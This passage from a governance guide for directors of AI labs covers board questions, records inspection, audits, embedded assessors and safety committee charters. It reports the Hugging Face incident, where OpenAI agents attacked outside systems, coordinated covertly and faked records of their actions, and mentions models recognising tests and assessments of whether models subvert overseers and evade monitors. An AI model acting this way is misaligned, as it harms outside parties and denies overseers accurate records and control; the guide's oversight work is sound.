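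The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. If the 300 runs were 30 situations with ten near-identical versions of each, they might count as only 30 runs, and the limit would rise to almost 10%. If the testers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. OpenAI says that a test should match the kind and length of task that the model will do in practice. The assumption that the runs resemble real use would fail completely if the model behaved better when it recognised a test, or if an attacker tried thousands of prompts to find one that works.

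### Questions to take into the meeting

A director could print this list and write the answers beside it. A worrying answer is a good reason to ask for the underlying document before voting, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

| Question | An answer that should worry her |
|---|---|
| Which scenario worries you most, and who could carry it out? | "We cover biological and cyber risks." |
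| Which dangers did you leave out, and why? | "None." |
| When did you choose the score that counts as crossing the threshold? | "Once we had the results." |
| How long did testers try to draw out the ability, and were scores still rising when they stopped? | "We ran the standard tests." |
| Did the model cheat or seem to recognise the test? | "We didn't look." |
| How does the result change if you score it differently? | One number, with no range |
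| How many independent runs support "no failures", and how closely do they match real use? | "It passed everything." |
| What share of the model's activity do you monitor? | "Monitoring is in place." |
| When did someone last get past a safeguard? | "Nobody ever has." |
| How likely is the worst scenario, and how far apart are your experts? | "Very unlikely, and we all agree." |
| Who disagrees with this recommendation, and may I read what they wrote? | "The team is fully behind it." |
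| Did you test the exact version you want to use or release? | "More or less." |
| What would you learn by waiting a month? | "We'd fall behind." |
| What would make you withdraw this recommendation? | "We'll keep an eye on it." |
| What have you told California about this model's risks? | "The lawyers handle that." |
| After an incident: which earlier paper was wrong, and who signed it? | "Nobody could have seen this coming." |

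## How can the director check that what the board is told is true?

Managers write the risk papers that directors use to judge them. A board can be misled even if nobody lies. A manager can report the more flattering of two tests, or answer only the question a director asked. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may shape that information to please the directors.

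When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the next year that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. With their own source of information, the directors could at least have shown whether what Altman told them about the processes was accurate.

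A director can check what the board is told in several ways, from a half-hour conversation to having a team of outsiders work in the lab for months. She can do the quickest checks alone but needs the other directors' votes for the rest.

### Asking people directly

The easiest check is a private session with the head of safety, without the chief executive or other managers. The board should hold one at every regular meeting, because a specially called session looks like an accusation. Two useful questions are "What did you ask for and not get?" and "Which sentence in this paper would you have written differently?" The minutes should record that the session took place, so that an outsider with access to them can confirm it.

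The head of safety usually depends on the chief executive for her job and bonus, so she may hold back even when she talks to the director in private. The director can also ask someone who ran the tests the same questions separately. If their answers differ, the director knows what to look into next.

Outside evaluators are less dependent on the chief executive, and they often know more than they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, labs shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the labs approved what it could disclose. In the summer of 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad, redacted summary and the evaluators could not disclose what was removed,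 according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A director should ask for the full report, which the company already has.

She should then call the author and ask what the company refused to show, what it changed in the draft, and what the work did not cover. For example, METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether the model could speed up AI research but not whether it follows its intended goals, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A director who heard only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume it had looked at both. She should also ask whether anyone has checked the fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that neither had verified this.

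### Inspecting the records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute gives every director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, gives directors a similar right.

Delaware judges have interpreted a director's right to company information broadly. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, the directors of Morgans Hotel Group had kept another director out of discussions of a deal, and Vice Chancellor Laster ordered the company to give him documents that included its lawyers' advice. He wrote that a company can withhold legal advice from a director if she agreed to this beforehand, if the board openly forms a committee without her, or if she and the company are so clearly in dispute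 that she can't expect its lawyers to advise her too.

In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can demand, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The new definition of records is in the same section of the statute as directors' right to inspect them, so a company could argue that directors can no longer demand raw test results either. A director can avoid that argument by getting the board to resolve in advance that any member may see any document a risk paper relies on.

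She doesn't need to read all of those documents, because a random sample can tell her a lot. Suppose a risk paper contains 60 factual claims, such as the number of test runs or the date of a security exercise, and five of them are wrong. If she picks ten claims at random and asks for the record behind each, her chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 × 47/57 × 46/56) ≈ 61%.

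With 20 claims the chance rises to about 88%. These odds hold only if she picks the claims herself, since managers would naturally offer the ones they are surest of. She also can't learn what the author left out by checking a sample of claims. If material concerns weapons or the lab's security, she should read it on the lab's premises and take no copies.

### When a director may rely on experts

A director who isn't an engineer has to trust someone's reading of the records. Section 141(e) of the same statute fully protects her if she relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company, or someone acting for it, chose them with reasonable care and she reasonably believes the subject is within their competence. An investor's director can easily miss the first condition. The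 statute probably doesn't protect her if she relies on a technical partner at her own fund, because the company didn't choose that person.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the roughly $140 million that Disney paid its departing president, the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders could overcome the protection directors get from relying on an expert by showing, among other things, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, that the subject was outside the expert's field, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. An evaluator's opinion on a model's coding ability therefore does not protect a board on the question of whether the model could help someone build biological weapons.

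Courts also look at what the expert and the director knew. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the chief executive's 20-minute talk did not count as a report that directors could rely on, because he knew so little about the agreement he was describing. In the *Emerging Communications* litigation (2004), a judge held a director personally liable for approving a buyout at $10.25 a share, although an investment bank had called the price fair. The judge valued the shares at $38.05, and the director, an expert on telecoms companies, had strong reason to know that the price was far too low. By the same reasoning, a director who has worked in machine learning has less excuse than a banker for accepting a weak safety test.

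The board can also hire its own adviser. A single director can't spend the company's money on this, so she needs a board vote. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 lets the audit committees of listed companies hire advisers at the company's expense, and a lab's board could adopt the same rule for safety. The board might, for instance, pay a biosecurity specialist to spend three days with the evidence behind a risk paper and write two pages on whether it supports the paper's conclusion. The directors should choose the specialist, set her question and receive her answer directly, so that she works for them rather than for the managers.

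### Internal audit

An internal audit team can watch how the company produces all its board papers, while an adviser sees only one at a time. In the arrangement Schuett recommends, the staff who build the models manage the risks, specialist risk teams support and challenge them, and internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board. The board gets an estimate of the risk from the executive in charge of it, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

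At a lab, such a team could question why staff ran some evaluations and not others. It could also sit in when they discuss the results, because the people who test a model often built it and want to ship it. Schuett is particularly concerned about safety frameworks. A pause would cost a lab a great deal, so its staff have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether people are following the framework or only ticking boxes.

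Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Most of this evidence is correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He also concedes that audits cause friction and might delay a release by weeks or months, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, and there is no standard method for auditing a frontier lab. He still thinks labs should combine internal audit with outside checks. That seems right, since a small team that can attend any meeting would learn things that an outsider with a fixed list of questions would miss.

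When Schuett revised the article in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have such a function, based on public information, and no lab appears to have announced one for catastrophic risk since. Alphabet and Meta have long had internal auditors, but they have traditionally worked on accounts and compliance. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, someone at each company should assure the board that its risk processes work, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent". A director can ask who that person is, how many staff they have, and what their last three reports found. If there are no reports, the company has no useful internal audit function.

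### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outsiders went into OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work in unusual detail. They report that they took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

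The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had suggested. The agreement left out four things a board would badly want to know: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The investigators questioned nine researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators could state whether they thought it had cut anything important, and they reported no important cuts beyond those marked in the text.

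They checked whether OpenAI's selection of evidence had left much out. On their first two visits, they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, picked by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board where the agents coordinated. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and from this estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A director could ask for the same test of any evidence a company selects for her.

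Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could but had to rely substantially on the agents' work. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. Sol was also an awkward choice because copies of it made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule this out.

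The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to spot. The account is still the best public evidence of what happened, and it shows how much three capable people can establish in six days when a company cooperates. A board would need a second inquiry to learn whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

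### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access to its models, records and staff. In September 2026, Altman promised to give these assessors "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes.

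| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tools missed | Saved copies of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
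| Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Six weeks; selected models, tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

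Apollo, which has published the most detail, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

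Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns by talking to an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. These rules restrict what Apollo can tell the public. A director should ask for a list of every attestation that OpenAI has declined, with the reasons.

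Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before it fired him, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed.

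OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also told NPR, according to Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

The critics are right about the pledge, since employees don't need permission to talk to a colleague. But these assessments may still reveal a lot. METR, for example, will set its own priorities within the run and choose which records to sample. The gap that should concern a director most is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

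### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has promised broader access but chosen a less independent assessor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first embedded assessor and describes access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic expects assessors to follow decisions about how staff build and deploy models, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

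Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. A damning report could hurt sales of a product that Accenture earns money by installing. Accenture therefore fails a test proposed by more than 100 AI researchers, who published a letter on the day the evaluation was announced arguing that assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

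Anthropic defends the choice partly by citing Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. It is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic is also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. Critics question METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

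There is good experimental evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Checking an AI lab is also much harder than measuring smoke and leaves more to a biased auditor's judgment.

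### Terms to insist on

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits from 2028, so labs will need to settle many of these terms anyway. A director who raises them now can help write the first contracts. She should ask the board to adopt the following terms before it approves an assessor.

| Term | What the contract should provide | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board and the assessor set the questions, which include whether the company followed its safety framework. The assessor may pursue a serious finding beyond them. | A published list of questions, including any the company rejected |
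| Access | The assessor draws its own samples and chooses whom to interview. Managers give a written reason for each refusal and send a copy to the board. | The number of refusals |
| Payment | Directors hire and dismiss the assessor. The fee is fixed in advance, and the assessor does no other significant business with the lab. | The fee and any other business between the two |
| Publication | The company has 30 days to request redactions, and only for security, privacy or trade secrets. The assessor may describe what the redactions hide in general terms. | A dated report with a statement on redactions |
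| Line to the board | The board receives the full report when managers do, and meets the assessor without them. The assessor may contact a named director at any time. | The date on which the board received the report |

Assessors could carry secrets to a rival, and managers will object on those grounds. Labs can reduce this risk without limiting the questions assessors investigate. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, its staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. A lab could also bar assessors from joining a competitor for a year afterward.

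The director probably won't get all five terms. If she has to choose, she should insist on the direct line to the board, which puts almost no burden on the company and exposes no secrets to outsiders. Directors who read the full report and talk to its authors can find out what managers withheld and vote for a wider scope next time.

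## What makes a board safety committee independent?

An outside assessor's report is of little use unless some directors have the time to read it and the power to act on it. A full board rarely has the time, so it can delegate the work to a board safety committee, a small group of directors who oversee the safety and security of the company's models.

People usually call a committee independent if its members don't work for the company. Stock exchanges use roughly this definition because their rules are meant to protect shareholders from managers. A safety committee also has to protect the public from decisions that would benefit both managers and shareholders, and someone who meets the exchanges' definition can still stand to make a fortune from the next launch. It is therefore more useful to check seven parts of independence separately.

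| Part | What to check | A sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who puts members on the committee and who can take them off | The chief executive chooses them |
| Financial stake | What each member, or the organisation they work for, gains from a launch | Members hold shares they can soon sell |
| Expertise | Whether any member could find the mistake in a bad evaluation | Everyone relies on one manager to explain the results |
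| Budget and advisers | Whether the committee can hire help without asking managers | The company's lawyers approve each invoice |
| Access to staff | Whether members can talk to any employee alone | Managers sit in on every conversation |
| Power to stop | Which activities need the committee's approval, and what happens if it doesn't answer | The committee only "reviews" or "advises" |
| Protection from being overruled | Who can reverse a decision, and whether outsiders would find out | Managers can go ahead and report later |

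### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The first members were three outside directors and Altman, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman therefore helped review decisions that he or his subordinates had made. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, joined that August. In September Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it authority to delay a release.

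The committee's present powers come mainly from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people whom a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She agreed not to object to the restructuring on several conditions, which are set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Four of them matter most here:

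- The committee stays with the OpenAI Foundation and does not move to OpenAI Group.
- It oversees how the whole organisation develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
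- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission.

The second condition is unusually strong. OpenAI decides which dangers its thresholds cover, so a committee that could only enforce them could not act on a danger that managers had left out. This committee can, for example, stop a model because of persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework.

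In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and three legal and policy advocates judged the deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no say over safety. They also pointed out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California can now step in if the committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. But a September 2024 board document apparently describes the committee's powers more fully, and OpenAI had not published it. An investor's director should ask to read it, because she needs to know what the committee's powers are to tell whether it is using them.

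The committee is less independent in how its members are appointed. When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and OpenAI Group had the same directors, including Altman, except that Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and nothing in Delaware's published conditions stops them from removing a committee member. Law professor Ellen Aprill said of directors who serve on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

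Shareholders can't remove a committee member from the Foundation's board. They can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. At the time of the restructuring the Foundation held 26% of the shares, so a dismissal it opposed would have needed the votes of about 90% of the other shares.

The Foundation has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares, but only if the value of OpenAI Group's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the valuation at the time would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed. The money would go to charity, which makes the incentive weaker than a personal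 one, but people who run a charity can still want very much for it to grow.

### Paul Christiano and the 2026 releases

Jennings also required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation met this requirement about seven weeks before the deadline, when it appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, according to the Foundation.

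Christiano greatly strengthens the committee's expertise. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. More recently he worked on testing frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains an adviser there but will take no part in its model evaluations or in anything concerning OpenAI.

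Christiano is also willing to disagree with OpenAI in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and said these figures reflected his subjective beliefs. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants outsiders to judge labs by behaviour and results they can verify.

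By that standard, the committee has shown outsiders very little. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days before Christiano published his statement. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, describes the committee as having the final say on such releases. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's safety incidents and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about his views. Stokel-Walker instead says that an internal advisory group assesses the risks, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then intervene.

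Both descriptions may be accurate. If a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the committee has the final say but exercises it only by objecting. A busy or poorly informed committee would approve every model by doing nothing. Neither account describes a vote on Astra, a condition the committee set, or a question it sent back. A director of OpenAI Group could settle the matter by asking for the date of the committee's decision and a list of what its members had read by then.

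### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides oversight between a trust outside the board and a committee within it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five financially disinterested trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company gave the Trust a special class of shares in 2023, with the right to elect and remove a growing number of directors. That number reached four of the seven in April 2026.

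Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who now elect their own successors for one-year terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four current ones:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve
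- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on defence and technology

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to please its managers. The Trust could remove that reason by barring trustees from working at Anthropic for two or three years after they leave.

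None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The original trustees included Christiano, who now oversees OpenAI. The Trust looks to thezvi like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be enough if it appoints directors who understand the models, but its recent appointees, Liddell and Narasimhan, come from finance and medicine.

The Trust also can't stop a launch directly. Its shares entitle it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and another senior manager decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then told the board and the Trust before releasing it. Notice gives the trustees a chance to object, but to block a launch that managers wanted, they would have to persuade their four directors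 to vote against it, or replace them. Managers could easily release the model before then. The Trust can dismiss the chief executive only through those directors, as NDTV Profit notes.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, needed because the design was experimental. It said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not say how large they were. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, without the details, outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

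Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks the arrangement is workable because of the failsafe. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if investors can remove the trustees, the trustees will back off before a fight gets that far. He and Idan Reiter compare the Trust with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom the food company Unilever agreed to keep when it bought the ice-cream maker in 2000. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also got the opposite of what they wanted when they dismissed Altman.

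Fried and Reiter draw on only three companies, and Anthropic's arrangement hasn't yet been tested. The two failures they describe involved much broader actions than delaying a model. Ben & Jerry's directors took a side in an international conflict, and OpenAI's dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why. Investors would have less reason to end an arrangement because a committee had held back one release for a month and given its reasons. The comparison therefore supports giving a committee a narrow, well-defined blocking power that it can use without setting off a fight for control of the company.

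Anthropic's stock listing has also changed who can overrule the Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders get a class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If so, outside investors no longer hold the failsafe alone, and its holders include the managers the Trust is supposed to check. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their special share, according to Financial Express, so the two Amodeis can't decide alone.

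### Anthropic's board committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard. The Trust elects both, so the founders can't vote them off the board in an ordinary election. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. But neither man has a background in AI research, and Narasimhan owns Anthropic shares. The committee also has only two members, so any disagreement is a tie, and when one is away the other is left alone.

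Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq allows an executive to serve there because the Trust's control of Anthropic makes it a controlled company. Nominating committees commonly recommend who serves on a board's other committees. A director should ask whether Amodei has any part in choosing the safety committee's members and, if so, propose that she recuse herself from that decision.

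It is also unclear who makes the final decision about a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. A director can fix this with a one-page resolution listing the decisions managers must bring to the committee.

### Google, Meta and xAI

As of 2025, none of the other three companies had a board committee devoted to catastrophic risk from AI. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee handled major risks of every kind, and Google DeepMind, its AI lab, left decisions about dangerous capabilities to councils of its own senior staff. Meta's audit and risk committee had a similarly broad role. SpaceX has to keep only its audit committee independent.

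Meta's privacy committee is a useful model from another field. Meta agreed to create this independent board committee in 2019, when it settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them. An outside assessor reports to them every quarter. Even a company with a controlling founder can therefore protect a committee from him, though in this case a regulator had to require it.

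### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
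2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. As Mascellino describes it, the fourth layer doesn't give the committee the power to stop anything, so a committee could fully comply by reading reports and asking managers to fix problems. The layer does give the committee its own source of information about the controls, which many boards lack.

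OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to complying with the accord. Both have a committee and have engaged outside assessors, although OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company that signed. Neither appears to have announced the internal audit team that the second layer seems to require. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI has set up the committee since signing. A director at any of these companies can ask which committee fills this role, who sits on it, and when it last heard from the internal team without other managers present. Managers can hardly call these questions hostile, since the company's leader signed the accord.

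### Should the investor's director join the committee?

There is a good case for including the investor's director on the committee. She doesn't report to the chief executive, and her fund can let her spend time on one company. As a member, she also gets better information, including the committee's legal advice, which the board might otherwise be able to withhold under *Kalisman*. If Fried is right that guardians fail when investors turn against them, the committee also benefits from having a member who can explain a delay to investors in terms they accept.

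US securities rules would probably not bar Spark's director from Anthropic's safety committee. The rules are strictest for a listed company's audit committee, and even there, a fund's stake of 10% or less generally does not disqualify its director. Spark's stake in Anthropic is far smaller than that.

The case against her is that her firm has a large financial interest in the committee's decisions. A decision that moves Anthropic's share price by 5% changes the value of Spark's $11 billion stake by about $550 million. Judges and regulators disqualify people over far smaller sums. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' returns when they decide on safety. If one of them were an investor's partner, nobody, perhaps including her, could be sure that she had done so. Her presence would also make it easier for critics to dismiss a sound decision to release a model.

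On balance, the investor's director should attend the committee's meetings and receive all its papers, but not vote to approve anything. Her objections should still count, because an investor who wants to delay a launch is usually arguing against her own fund's interest, which makes her more believable than when she argues for going ahead. This doesn't hold if her fund also has money in a competitor, because the competitor might gain from the delay. She should leave the room if her register of interests shows such a stake.

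If the board has too few qualified people without her, she could serve as a full member but never as chair. No approval should depend on her vote for its majority.

### A model charter

A committee's charter sets out its membership, powers and procedures. The outline below would suit a board of seven to ten people.

| Clause | Outline |
|---|---|
| Remit | Managers need the committee's approval for large training runs, internal deployment and public release of frontier models. The committee may act on dangers that the safety framework omits. |
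| Members | Three to five directors who have not worked for the company in the past three years. At least one has done technical work on AI safety. Members hold no shares in the company or its competitors and receive a fixed fee in cash. |
| Appointment | Directors who are not executives choose the members for three-year terms. They can remove one early only by a two-thirds vote and with published reasons. |
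| Budget and staff | The committee has at least four full-time staff, whom only it can hire or dismiss, and may engage outside advisers up to an annual limit. |
| Access | Members and their staff may read any record and speak to any employee alone. |
| Meetings | Monthly for three hours, including half an hour without managers. Within 24 hours of a serious incident. |
| Quorum and votes | A majority of members must attend, including one with technical expertise. Approval needs a majority of the whole committee, not just of those present. |
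| Default | Without approval, the activity does not start or expand. If the committee hasn't answered within ten working days of receiving a complete risk paper, the question goes to the full board. |
| Suspension | An approval lapses if two people entitled to attend object in writing, until the committee votes again. |
| Overruling | Only the full board can reverse a decision, by a two-thirds vote in which executives take no part. The company announces this within seven days. |
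| Records | Minutes list the papers read, the votes and any dissent. Each year the company publishes how many requests the committee approved, changed, delayed and refused. |

The most important term in this charter is that managers must persuade the committee before a release can go ahead, whereas under the procedure Stokel-Walker describes at OpenAI, the committee has to notice a problem, meet and agree before it can stop one. The ten-day limit answers most of the objection managers will raise, that a few slow part-time directors could ruin the company. If the committee misses the deadline, the decision goes to the full board, and the delay never counts as approval. Managers should also be free to reduce a risk without asking, for instance by patching a flaw or cutting off access.

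Under the suspension clause, an approval lasts only while fewer than two people object. The clause is worded this way because Delaware law lets a company require more than a majority for a committee's decisions, but not less, so the charter can't simply let two members out of five halt a release. The investor's director could be one of the two objectors even if she has no vote.

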